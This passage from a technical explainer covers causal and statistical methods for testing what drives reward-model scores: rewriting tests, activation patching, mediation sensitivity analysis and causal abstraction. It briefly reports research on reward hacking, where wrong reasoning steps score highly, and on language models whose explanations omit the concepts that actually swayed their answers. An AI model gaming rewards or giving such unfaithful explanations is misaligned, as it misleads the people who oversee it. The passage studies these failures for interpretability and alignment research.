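true effect + e₁ − e₀

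The effect of typo correction cancels out because typos are equally likely to be corrected whether the rewrite increases or decreases the attribute. But changing an attribute often changes others with it. If GPT-4o adds detail when it makes an answer more accurate and removes detail when it makes one less accurate, the estimate for accuracy includes an effect of detail.

In the sentiment sample, GPT-4o made one response negative by changing a list of what a criminal justice degree can provide into a list of what it can't. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the meaning. RATE attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, though the first rewrite also reversed the response's factual claims. This response accounts for about a third of the estimate for all ten.

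Errors can also accumulate. If each rewrite adds polish that raises the score by one point, the second rewrite gains one more point from polish than the first. The estimated effect is then one point too high for responses that originally had the attribute and one point too low for the others. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but the groups' separate averages differ by two points even if the true effect is the same for both.

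The other assumption is that the unwanted changes add to the score independently of everything else. If accuracy raises a reward model's score more in well-edited text, the effect RATE measures in text that GPT-4o has edited will be larger than the effect in the original responses.

Reber and colleagues also checked whether the estimate stays stable as the dataset changes. They used 5,148 responses with human ratings and gradually increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect on ArmoRM's score rose, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. This shows that rewriting removes the influence of the dataset, but an estimate with a constant error of e₁ − e₀ would also stay constant.

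### Other controls for rewriting

Some attributes are easy to change without a language model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) replaces only the final boxed answer in a mathematics solution. The new answer then contradicts the reasoning, and that contradiction alone could lower the score. It helps to also replace wrong answers with correct ones, because a contradiction can't explain why the score rises.

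Another control is a placebo edit. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), which studies question answering from retrieved documents, masks the correct answer in a text and subtracts the effect of masking something else. For the false answer about leaves, a researcher could delete the sentence about the autumn hormone and compare the change in score with the change from deleting an equally long, harmless sentence.

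*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares two opposite rewrites of the same paper by the same model. This cancels the general effect of rewriting, as in RATE, and errors can't accumulate because each text is rewritten only once. It doesn't cancel side effects that differ between the two directions of rewriting.

The two-way test that He and colleagues applied to stated reasons has a similar safeguard. If rewriting raised scores in general, it would help reasons pass when a behavior is added but not when it is removed. On FsfairX, 45.6% of GPT-4o's reasons passed when the behavior was added and 43.5% when it was removed, so there is little sign of a large general effect.

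Researchers also need to check that a rewrite preserved the meaning, and language models are unreliable at this. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four models judged passages in which a small edit had altered a claim, for example from "often" to "always". When the edit was part of a broader rewrite, the best model wrongly approved 18 of 78 passages and the worst approved 61 of 77. One model described the change correctly but called it minor and approved the passage. With a checklist of what to compare, three of the models made at most one error each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80 passages.

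### Comparing cited concepts with influential ones

Rewriting can also test an explanation by checking whether the concepts it mentions are the ones that change the output. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way on multiple-choice questions. None of these is a reward model, but the method needs only inputs and outputs.

GPT-4o first listed the concepts in each question, such as a patient's symptoms or a person's wealth. It then rewrote the question to change or remove one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version and calculated two numbers for each concept:

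- The *causal concept effect* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after the change, averaged over the possible changes. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero if they are the same.
- The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer.

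*Faithfulness* is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. The table gives examples from two questions, one about which of two volunteers at a bake sale was incompetent and the other about how to treat a patient who had collapsed.

| Model and question | Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bake sale | The volunteers' wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |
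| GPT-4o, bake sale | The tasks they were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 |

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence. For the bias questions, for example, the 90% interval was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

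A model can get a high faithfulness score despite a serious omission in its explanations. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question because it cited the volunteers' tasks, which did affect its answers. But only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. The causal effect is also unsigned, so an explanation could get the direction of an influence wrong and still count as faithful.

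Matton and colleagues measured direct effects instead of total effects because they reasoned that an explanation should mention what influenced the answer directly, not what influenced it through another fact. For example, a patient's eating disorder may lower her blood pressure. The total effect of the disorder on the model's answer would include the effect of the lower blood pressure. Measuring the direct effect means changing the disorder in the question but leaving the blood pressure as it was.

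In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) try both kinds of edit on tabular records. One changes only a sensitive feature, while the other lets a language model also change any features it predicts depend on the sensitive one.

"Direct" here refers to the facts in the question. With respect to the model's activations, the same edit measures a total effect, because every activation can change in response to the new text. Similarly, RATE tries to hold the other attributes of the response fixed but does not restrict what happens inside the reward model.

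### The attribute as treatment, the concept as mediator

A perfect rewrite would therefore establish an attribute's total effect on the score, but not whether the model's representation of the matching concept mediated that effect. Suppose a researcher corrects the false answer about leaves and the score rises by three points. The reward model may have detected that the answer was now accurate, or it may have responded to the removal of the unusual phrase "autumn hormone" without estimating accuracy at all. The two scores would be the same in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right.

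A total effect of zero is also ambiguous, because opposing effects can cancel.

Separating these possibilities requires changing the text and the activations independently. The full design has four runs: the original, the rewrite, the rewrite with the original's reading, and the original with the rewrite's reading. For the padded answer about leaves, whose reading rose from 1 to 3, the scores were 2, 10, 4 and 6. The first two runs are an ordinary rewriting test, and the other two use activation patching to show how much of the effect depends on the reading. The table compares this result with others that the four runs could have produced:

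| Original | Rewrite | Rewrite with old reading | Original with new reading | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | The reading carries the whole effect |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | The reading carries none of it |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | The reading carries five points and other routes carry three |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Both matter, and each strengthens the other |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | The score rises only if the text and the reading both change |
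| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Either change is enough |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 5 | The reading adds three points and other routes remove three |

A rewriting test alone would miss the case in the last row. The result in the second row has two possible causes, so the researcher needs to record the readings as well as the scores. If the reading rose from 1 to 3, the score doesn't depend on it in these runs. If it stayed at 1, both swaps replaced a number with itself, and the result doesn't show whether the model uses accuracy. The researcher would then need a different rewrite, such as one that makes the answer false while keeping its length and format.

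This design has the problems of both methods. If a language model wrote the padded version, general polish may have affected both the reading and the score. One remedy is to use RATE's two rewrites as the pair, which removes this confounder under the same assumptions as before. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) warns that interactions with other mediators can distort patching results.

The choice of which activations to swap also matters. Anderson and colleagues swap whole layers to capture most of the information about the sensitive feature, accepting that this may also move unrelated information. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) is more selective. It adds a suggestion to a language model's prompt, then swaps activations between the runs with and without it. Because the prompts differ in length, it matches the activations by their position in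 the response. In a Gemma model, the activations at filler words carried more of the suggestion's effect, while in a DeepSeek model those at the question carried more.

Among the experiments on reward models, Shinoda and colleagues' comes close to this design. Besides fixing style-related neurons at their medians, they gave one response the other's neuron values, which corresponds to a natural direct effect. But they judged these methods by benchmark accuracy, and the two responses in each pair differed in many ways besides style. Sun and colleagues' 500 format pairs would suit the full design better because the two versions in each pair differ only in Markdown. However, Sun and colleagues deleted the formatting features instead of swapping their values between the two versions, so their experiment lacks the third and fourth runs.

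## Unmeasured confounding and sensitivity analysis

The four-run design works because the researcher chooses the value of the accuracy reading. Researchers who can't set the reading must rely on records of which version of a response the model scored, its accuracy reading, and its score. An *unmeasured confounder*, an unrecorded variable that affects both the mediator and the score, can make a concept with no effect look like a mediator. *Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong such a variable would have to be to change the conclusion.

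### Why a random response is not enough

The standard estimate from records requires *sequential ignorability*, which Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define by two conditions. Let T be the version of the response, M the mediator, R the score, and X the recorded background, such as the topic of the prompt. With ⊥ meaning "is statistically independent of", the conditions are

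{R(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T, given X

R(t′, m) ⊥ M(t), given T = t and X

Among prompts with the same background, the version that the model scores must be as good as random. Among prompts that also share the same version, the value of the mediator must be as good as random. Every value of the mediator must be possible for each combination of version and background.

If all this holds, researchers can calculate the score that rewritten answers would get with the original answers' readings, without overwriting anything. For one background, the formula is

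E[R(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[R | T = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | T = 0)

The formula takes the average score of rewritten answers at each value of M, then sums these averages, weighted by how often the original answers had each value. Kawakami and Tian also use this formula, with an integral instead of a sum for continuous mediators.

Randomly choosing which version the model scores guarantees the condition on T. It doesn't help meet the condition on M, because how accurate an answer seems isn't randomized. Suppose half the prompts are easy (U = 1) and half are hard (U = 0). An outside rater gives each answer an accuracy rating M = T + 2U. The reward model's score is R = T + 3U, so the rating has no effect on the score.

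| Version | Prompt | Accuracy rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hard | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Easy | 2 | 3 |
| Rewrite | Hard | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite | Easy | 3 | 4 |

A researcher who doesn't record difficulty would find that R = −0.5T + 1.5M fits all four rows exactly. Since the rewrite raises the rating by one point, the analysis gives an indirect effect of 1.5 and a direct effect of −0.5. The true indirect effect is 0 and the true direct effect is 1. Both pairs add up to the total effect of 1, which the coin toss protects from confounding, so the researcher can't tell from the total or the perfect fit that the division is wrong.

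Recording the difficulty would reveal the problem but not solve it, because answers with the same version and difficulty all have the same rating, which leaves no different ratings to compare. Reward models always have this problem if the mediator is an internal reading, because the text completely determines the reading. Adjusting for a few features of the text may miss a confounder, while adjusting for the whole text leaves no variation in the reading. Only an intervention can produce different readings for the same text.

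Researchers can at least score both versions of every answer and compare the change in M with the change in R. This cancels any confounder that adds the same amount to both versions, as prompt difficulty does here, but not anything that the rewrite itself changes.

### Confounders that the rewrite creates

A padded answer may be more fluent than the original, and fluency may raise both the accuracy rating and the score. Let L be fluency, and suppose that

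L = 2T + noise, M = L + noise, and R = L + M

where the two noise terms are independent and equally large. The rewrite raises the score by 2 through M and by 2 through fluency alone.

| Analysis | Effect through M | Effect avoiding M |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 2 | 2 |
| Fluency left out | 3 | 1 |
| Fluency held fixed throughout | 0 | 0 |

If we don't adjust for fluency at all, we attribute some of its effect to M. Adjusting for it throughout removes the whole effect of the rewrite, because the rewrite acts only through fluency. To get the right answer, we multiply the effect of T on M without adjusting for fluency, which is 2, by the effect of M on R after adjusting for fluency, which is 1. This gives 2.

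That calculation works here because the effects add. Imai and colleagues explain that, in general, when the treatment affects a confounder, even a recorded one, researchers can't recover natural effects from records without a further assumption. One such assumption is that the treatment's direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. The padded-answer example violated this assumption because its direct effect, 1 + m, varied with the mediator.

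Interventional effects can accommodate recorded confounders of this type. But *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) warns that unrecorded ones can still bias these effects, and it derives corrections for a single unrecorded yes-or-no variable. Confounding effects with opposite signs don't reliably remove the bias either. In simulations, *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* found that omitting a confounder produced a broadly similar pattern of bias whether both confounders raised the mediator or one or both lowered it.

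Such confounders are probably common in tests of reward models, because the side effects of rewriting may affect both a concept rating and the score.

### When this matters for a reward model

Researchers who have the model's weights and have located the mediator can overwrite it, which removes confounding between the mediator and the score. Apart from small numerical variations, a fixed reward model's score depends only on the text, so any confounder must be a property of the prompt or response. Confounding can still arise in several ways.

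If the model is closed, customers might see its overall score and attribute ratings but not its activations. They could change the text, but they couldn't change the accuracy rating while leaving the text alone.

The measure of the concept may also come from outside the reward model, for example when people or another language model rate the answers for accuracy. Changing such a rating can't change the reward model's score, because the rating is only a proxy for the model's internal assessment of accuracy, which nobody has located. The rater also sees the same text as the reward model and may respond to the same surface features. If both started from the same language model, they may also misread the same passages.

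Finally, an intervention may change more than the intended variable, as when the difference-of-averages direction mixed accuracy with length. Accuracy and length were already confounded in the answers used to find that direction, so repeating the intervention on new answers would give the same misleading result.

### How strong the confounder would have to be

Imai and colleagues' sensitivity analysis starts from the usual linear equations. Suppose a regression on recorded data gives

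M = 0.8T + e₂ and R = 0.3T + 0.5M + e₃

where both errors have a variance of 1. The errors contain everything else that makes M and R vary from answer to answer. If a hidden variable affects both, the errors are correlated, and the regression coefficient of 0.5 is wrong. Let ρ be this correlation. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. For any other value, the indirect effect is

(ασ₁/σ₂) · [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))]

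Here α is the effect of T on M, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of e₂. When the researcher predicts R from T alone, σ₁ is the standard deviation of the residuals, and ρ̃ is their correlation with e₂. The researcher can estimate every term in the formula from the data except ρ.

In the example, α is 0.8 and σ₂ is 1. The part of R that T doesn't predict is 0.5e₂ + e₃, with a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. So σ₁ is about 1.118, and ρ̃ is 0.5/1.118, or about 0.447. With these values, the formula reduces to

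indirect effect = 0.40 − 0.8ρ/√(1 − ρ²)

| Error correlation ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.447 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.90 |

The total effect stays at 0.70 as ρ varies. The indirect effect reaches zero when ρ equals ρ̃, the correlation between the accuracy rating and the score among answers of the same version, because a hidden confounder would then account for that whole correlation.

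Researchers can't choose a row from the records alone. Imai and colleagues prove that, under this linear model, every ρ between −1 and 1 fits the data equally well and that the indirect effect could be any number. Researchers need outside knowledge of the confounding's strength and direction.

In their example, a 1997 experiment, 136 students watched a news report that treated a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public order version made students less tolerant of the Klan, and the estimated effect through their concern for public order was −0.51 on a seven-point scale. This estimate reaches zero only at an error correlation of −0.68, so a positive correlation could not reduce it to zero.

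Political ideology is an obvious confounder. Imai and colleagues expect conservatives to care more about public order and also, in some cases, to be more tolerant of the Klan. That would make the error correlation positive and the true indirect effect even more negative than the estimate. For a reward model, the obvious confounders instead make a concept's rating look more important than it is. Fluency, for example, probably raises both accuracy ratings and scores.

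Some estimates are less robust. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* (2026) tests whether migration explains how bushfires affect the supply of doctors in Australia. Its estimates reach zero at an error correlation of about 0.10, and their confidence intervals include zero even assuming no confounding.

### Judging whether 0.45 is plausible

Imai and colleagues show that the square of the error correlation, ρ², equals the share of the remaining variance in M that the confounder explains, multiplied by the same share for R. Since 0.447² is 0.20, a confounder could remove the indirect effect by explaining 45% of the remaining variance in both, or 40% in one and 50% in the other. It can't remove the effect if it explains less than 20% in either one, however much it explains in the other.

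Researchers can then compare the hypothetical confounder with a real variable. Length is a natural choice for a reward model. It should be the length of the original answer, because the rewrite changes the length of the final one and this analysis doesn't cover confounders that the treatment affects. Earlier results give a rough idea of how strong length's associations are. Length had a standardized coefficient of 0.09 for how factual people found a response, and a rank correlation of 0.611 with the scores of the old DeBERTa reward model.

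If these figures applied to the same answers, length would produce an error correlation of about 0.09 × 0.611, or 0.055, and the indirect effect would fall only from 0.40 to 0.36. An AI rater might depend more on length. If its accuracy ratings correlated with length at 0.5, the error correlation would be about 0.31 and the indirect effect 0.14. The effect would disappear only if that correlation with length reached 0.73, which would produce an error correlation of about 0.45. Length alone seems an implausible source of an error correlation that large when people supply the ratings, but less so when an AI rater does.

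This comparison combines figures from different datasets, so it only illustrates how the calculation works. It also considers one confounder at a time. If formatting, fluency and prompt difficulty all push ratings and scores in the same direction, their contributions to the error correlation add up.

The strongest confounder may be one that nobody recorded. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares estimates from ordinary usage records with a randomized experiment on the same software feature. Careful analysis of the records recovered the feature's effect on general device performance, but no method recovered the experimental result for a second, more targeted measure of performance. The researchers' sensitivity analysis used the recorded variables as benchmarks, leaving them out one at a time. This is sensible, but it can't measure a variable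 that is missing from the records.

There appears to be no published sensitivity analysis of this kind for a reward model. The closest study, *The Language of Approval* (2025), estimates how features of people's writing affect the positive feedback they receive from other people online. The researchers added simulated confounders of increasing strength until each estimated effect was no longer statistically significant. For the key features other than toxicity, this required a partial R² above 0.13, meaning the confounder explained more than 13% of the variance left after accounting for the other variables. The strongest measured confounder reached 0.12, so a hidden variable only slightly stronger might be enough to make these effects lose significance.

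### E-values and bounds

A different type of sensitivity analysis suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer beats a fixed competitor. The *E-value*, as VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, define it, is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away their association. A risk ratio is one probability divided by another. For mediation, Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, derived the formula

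E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

where RR is the estimated direct effect as a risk ratio above 1. They applied it to a study of a genetic variant that may cause lung cancer partly by making people smoke more. The estimated direct effect, avoiding smoking, was 1.72, which gives 1.72 + √(1.72 × 0.72), or 2.83.

Suppose a rewrite raises an answer's chance of winning from 60% to 80% when its accuracy rating stays at the original level. The risk ratio is 1.33 and the E-value is 2. The formula comes from a limit on how much a confounder can distort the ratio:

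largest distortion = AB / (A + B − 1)

A is the confounder's association with the version of the answer, among answers with the same accuracy rating, and B is its association with winning. When both are 2, the limit is 4/3, which is exactly enough to produce the observed ratio.

Even though versions are randomly assigned, comparing answers with equal ratings creates an association between version and prompt difficulty. If padding raises ratings, a plain answer with the same rating as a padded one probably had some other advantage, such as an easier prompt. Statisticians call this *collider bias*.

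Few people have an intuition about the size of A, so Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Mediational E-values*, replaced A with the confounder's association with the mediator. This makes the limit only approximate, but it held in over 99% of the cases they simulated. They use the result for both direct and indirect effects. A typical report, *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, gives a mediational E-value of 1.92 for the indirect effect of low education on women's health through working conditions, health behavior and earlier health.

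An E-value is calculated only from the size of the estimate, so it contains no information about which confounders the researchers measured or are likely to have missed. It also depends on how they define the outcome. If the rewrite raises the chance of winning from 60% to 80%, the risk ratio for winning is 1.33 and its E-value is 2. The same change lowers the chance of losing from 40% to 20%. That risk ratio is 0.5, which is inverted to 2 and gives an E-value of 3.41. Both E-values are valid on their own scales, but a reader who saw only 3.41 would think the result more robust than one who saw only 2.

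The E-value can also be too pessimistic. *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding* (Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2024) shows this with a numerical example. In terms of a reward model, original answers win 54% of the time, and the standard formula estimates that rewritten answers would win 76% of the time if they had the originals' ratings. The risk ratio, calculated from unrounded figures, is 1.39, and the E-value is 2.13. No confounder could explain this effect away, even though the E-value seems modest.

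The proof uses *bounds*, limits on an effect that hold however strong the confounding is. In the example, 90% of the rewritten answers have a high accuracy rating and win, while 31% of the originals have a low rating. In the worst case, the rewrites of that 31% are all among the winning 90%, and each would lose if it had its original's low rating. That still leaves 59% winning, more than the originals' 54%, so the rewrite must have some direct effect.

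Bounds are often much less informative than this. Ding and VanderWeele consider bounds that assume no limit on confounding too wide for most practical uses. Sjölander and Waernbaum's improved bounds combine both approaches, but they require a yes-or-no mediator and were no tighter than the earlier bounds in most simulated cases.

### Causal Reward Adjustment

One method for reward models treats their internal features as confounders. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) study process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. One such model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. Song and colleagues attribute these errors to features like style, step length and stock phrases. In their causal diagram, these features influence the text of the reasoning and, separately, the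 labels annotators give it.

The standard remedy for a confounder Z of X and Y is *backdoor adjustment*:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

To apply it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the reward model and looked for features whose activations differed between "reward hacking" steps, which were wrong but scored highly, and all other steps. To score a new step, their method sets the selected features to a series of values, records the reward model's score for each, and averages the scores, weighted by how common each value is.

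Three language models wrote solutions, and two process reward models chose among them. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (school problems), with gains in all twelve comparisons. Changing the selected features lowered the scores of reward hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected other steps, while changing random features had almost no effect. But the accuracy results don't include controls that change random features or use only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so some of the gain might come from passing the activations through the autoencoder.

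The features are mediators of the model's score, not confounders, because the reward model computes them from the text and they lie on the causal path from the text to the score. The experiment with random features supports this by showing that the selected features affect the score. The backdoor adjustment formula also doesn't apply, because it requires the average score of a given text at several values of Z, and each text has only one. The method obtains the other scores by intervening, which is a good experiment but measures a different quantity.

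That quantity is an average of controlled scores. The difference between two responses' adjusted scores is therefore an average controlled direct effect, which excludes the effect through the selected features. For the padded answer, averaging over accuracy readings of 1 and 3 would shrink the gap from 8 to 3, just as fixing both readings at 2 did. Taking 3 for the total effect of the rewrite would be a mistake familiar from epidemiology. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* simulates this mistake and finds that, for a single mediator, the bias depends more on the mediator's effect on the outcome than on the exposure's effect on the mediator.

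Removing a feature's influence is reasonable if the feature is mere style, but the selection procedure doesn't establish that it is. Every reward hacking step is both wrong and high-scoring, so a feature might stand out because it accompanies high scores in general, including deserved ones. Neutralizing it would then remove useful information along with the bias. The averaging may also be unnecessary. If a feature simply adds to the score, averaging over its values gives the same result as fixing it at its mean, which is close to what Shinoda and colleagues did with neurons.

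Confounding may still help explain how the bias arose in training. The source of a problem is a more plausible confounder than style, because annotators see style only by reading the text, so it can't easily influence their labels any other way. If one collection of problems has both a distinctive style and lenient annotators, a reward model can learn to reward the style even though the style had no effect on any annotator.

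### Confounded concept labels

Concept labels can be confounded too. Suppose accuracy A and length L are independent, each with a variance of 1, and people's accuracy ratings are A + 0.5L because long answers seem better researched. If the reward model's score equals L, accuracy has no effect on it. A regression of the score on the ratings still gives a coefficient of 0.5/1.25, or 0.4, and the researcher would conclude that accuracy raises the score.

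Bahadori and Heckerman studied this problem for concept-based explanations of classifiers in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2021). They proposed a two-stage regression that aims to remove confounding information from the concepts before ranking them by importance. The technique comes from work on *instrumental variables*. An instrument is a variable that changes the supposed cause, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through that cause.

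For a reward model, a randomly chosen factual correction could serve as an instrument. In the example, correcting an error without changing the length would raise the accuracy rating but not the score. Dividing the change in score by the change in rating gives zero, the true effect of accuracy.

The correction must affect the score only through accuracy, but removing an odd phrase such as "autumn hormone" might also affect it in other ways. Imai and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier proposal to use the treatment as an instrument. That proposal assumes that the direct effect is zero, although a mediation analysis is often meant partly to estimate that effect.

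### Errors that sensitivity analysis doesn't cover

Even without a confounder, measuring the mediator poorly can bias the estimated effects. VanderWeele (2016), a review of mediation methods, introduces separate sensitivity techniques for measurement error. In the linear example, the true indirect effect is 0.40. If the researcher has only a noisy label for M, with random errors of variance 1, the noise halves the estimated coefficient of M from 0.5 to 0.25. The estimated indirect effect is then 0.20, and the estimated direct effect rises from 0.30 to 0.50.

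An error-correlation analysis of the noisy data would start from an estimate of the indirect effect that is too low. The effect would appear to vanish at an error correlation of 0.32 instead of 0.45, so a real mediator would look weaker and less robust to confounding than it is. Averaging four independent labels for each answer would bring the estimated effect back up to 0.32, but it wouldn't remove errors that all the raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

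The assumed order of events can also be wrong. Imai and colleagues mention that in the Klan experiment, students may have first formed an opinion about the rally and then adjusted their general attitudes to match. Similarly, if a language model sees a reward model's score before it rates the answer's accuracy, the score may cause the rating. Every row of a sensitivity table would then be wrong, because the calculation assumes that the mediator comes before the outcome.

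## Whether the variable tested is the concept named

Patching can show that a variable carries part of an effect on the score, but it doesn't show that the variable represents the concept it is named after. A direction labeled "helpfulness" may carry the effect because it tracks helpfulness, or because it tracks something that often accompanies helpfulness, such as length. To find out which, researchers have to compare how well the direction tracks helpfulness with how well it tracks the alternatives.

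### A mediator with the wrong name

The problem already appears in an invented network with two activations. Let H be 1 for a helpful answer and 0 for an unhelpful one, and let L be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The activations and the score are

a₁ = H + L, a₂ = H − L, r = 1.5a₁ + 0.5a₂

| Answer | a₁ | a₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, unhelpful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, unhelpful | 1 | −1 | 1 |
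| Short, helpful | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Long, helpful | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose a researcher labels a₁ "helpfulness" because it is higher for helpful answers. Copying a₁ from the short helpful answer into the short unhelpful one raises the score from 0 to 1.5. The total effect of helpfulness is 2, so a₁ accounts for 75% of it, which would count as a success in a mediation test.

But copying a₁ from the long unhelpful answer into the short unhelpful one also raises the score by 1.5. The total effect of padding is only 1, because the change in a₂ lowers the score by 0.5. The variable a₁ mediates both changes, so "helpfulness" is the wrong name for it.

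### Four tests of the name

A variable that represents helpfulness should meet four conditions:

1. It changes when helpfulness changes and other qualities stay the same.
2. It stays the same when other qualities change and helpfulness does not.
3. Changing it has the predicted effect on kinds of input that the researcher did not use to find it.
4. It carries more of the effect than random variables and placebos do.

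Making a short answer helpful raises a₁ from 0 to 1, so a₁ responds to helpfulness. But padding an unhelpful answer raises a₁ by the same amount, so it is not specific to helpfulness. In a real model, few variables would be completely unaffected by a change in another quality, so it is more useful to compare how much the variable changes with each one.

The researcher could try a new kind of input, prompts that ask for one sentence, where the helpful answers are short and the unhelpful ones are long. If a₁ were helpfulness, copying its value from a long unhelpful answer into a short helpful one should lower the score. But both answers have an a₁ of 1, so the score stays at 2.

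*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a variable that did much better on new inputs. Gemma-2-27B, a Google language model, was given lists such as "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," and had to continue with the capital of the last city's country. It could do this by first inferring the country, which the prompt never names. The researchers took prompts whose answers were calling codes instead of capitals, and copied the output of two attention heads from those prompts into the capital prompts. If the heads carry the country, copying from a prompt about a Canadian city should push the model towards Ottawa, although Ottawa answers neither prompt. If they carry the other prompt's answer, copying should favor a calling code. In one such experiment, the capital predicted by the country explanation reached the model's top ten answers at least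 73% of the time and first place more than 40% of the time. Without the copying, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

The comparison with random variables needs care because random directions can be very easy to beat. For a linear reward head w and two answers whose states differ by d, patching along a direction u of length 1 changes the score by (u·d)(u·w). The average over all directions in n dimensions is (d·w)/n, or 1/n of the full effect. In the two-activation network, a random direction carries half the effect of helpfulness on average, so 75% is unimpressive. In a state with 4,096 dimensions, it carries about 0.02% on average, and a direction fitted to almost anything might carry more.

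A stricter placebo is a direction fitted the same way as the real one, but to shuffled or irrelevant labels, as in the control tasks for probes. The most informative comparison is with the direction for another concept suspected of explaining the effect. In the small network, all of the effect of helpfulness goes through (1, 1)/√2 and none through the direction for length, (1, −1)/√2. The model represents helpfulness as the average of a₁ and a₂ rather than as a₁.

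Mueller and colleagues list similar criteria for a good mediator, which should be sparse, general, selective and faithful to the original model. A selective mediator explains the phenomenon of interest and as little else as possible. They note that researchers often measure faithfulness but rarely generality, and that many assume selectivity will follow from sparsity and faithfulness. The variable a₁ is a counterexample because it is a single number with a large effect but isn't selective.

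### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal abstraction* is a framework for checking a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a small algorithm with named variables and states which part of the network corresponds to each variable. The explanation holds if interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have the same results.

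The usual check is the *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching that compares the network's output with an algorithm's prediction. The researcher runs the network on a base input but gives one part the value it has on a source input, then makes the same swap in the algorithm to get the predicted output. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the two outputs match. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers usually estimate it from a random sample because there are too many pairs of inputs to test.

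For the two-activation network, the natural algorithm has two concepts and a score:

S = 2H + L

The algorithm gives the right score for all four answers. If we swap only helpfulness from the long unhelpful answer (the source) into the short helpful one (the base), the algorithm predicts a score of 2·0 + 0 = 0.

| Part of the network matched to H | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 2 |
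| (a₁ + a₂)/2 | 0 | 0 |

There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source from the four answers. When a₁ stands for H, the network matches the algorithm only in the four cases where the base and the source are the same answer. When the average of a₁ and a₂ stands for H, it matches in all 16. The interchange test thus rejects labeling a₁ as H, even though a₁ affects the score. Researchers should leave out swaps that change nothing, or report them separately, because here they give the wrong label a match rate of 25%.

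A real reward model returns a number with many decimal places, so exact matches would be rare. Researchers could instead measure the error in the predicted score, or count a match when the network and the algorithm give the same response the higher score.

Neither activation in the example equals H by itself, so the researcher has to change coordinates before swapping. *Distributed alignment search* automates this step. In the general form described in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), an invertible function, the *alignment map*, turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher reserves a block of coordinates for each variable, swaps one block between two runs, and converts the result back into activations. Gradient descent adjusts the map so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely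 as possible. In the original method, the map is linear and amounts to a rotation.

The blocks must not overlap, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* warns that they may in real networks. The correspondence between blocks and variables is also an extra claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all matching interventions does not establish where in the network each variable sits.

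### False positives from dormant pathways

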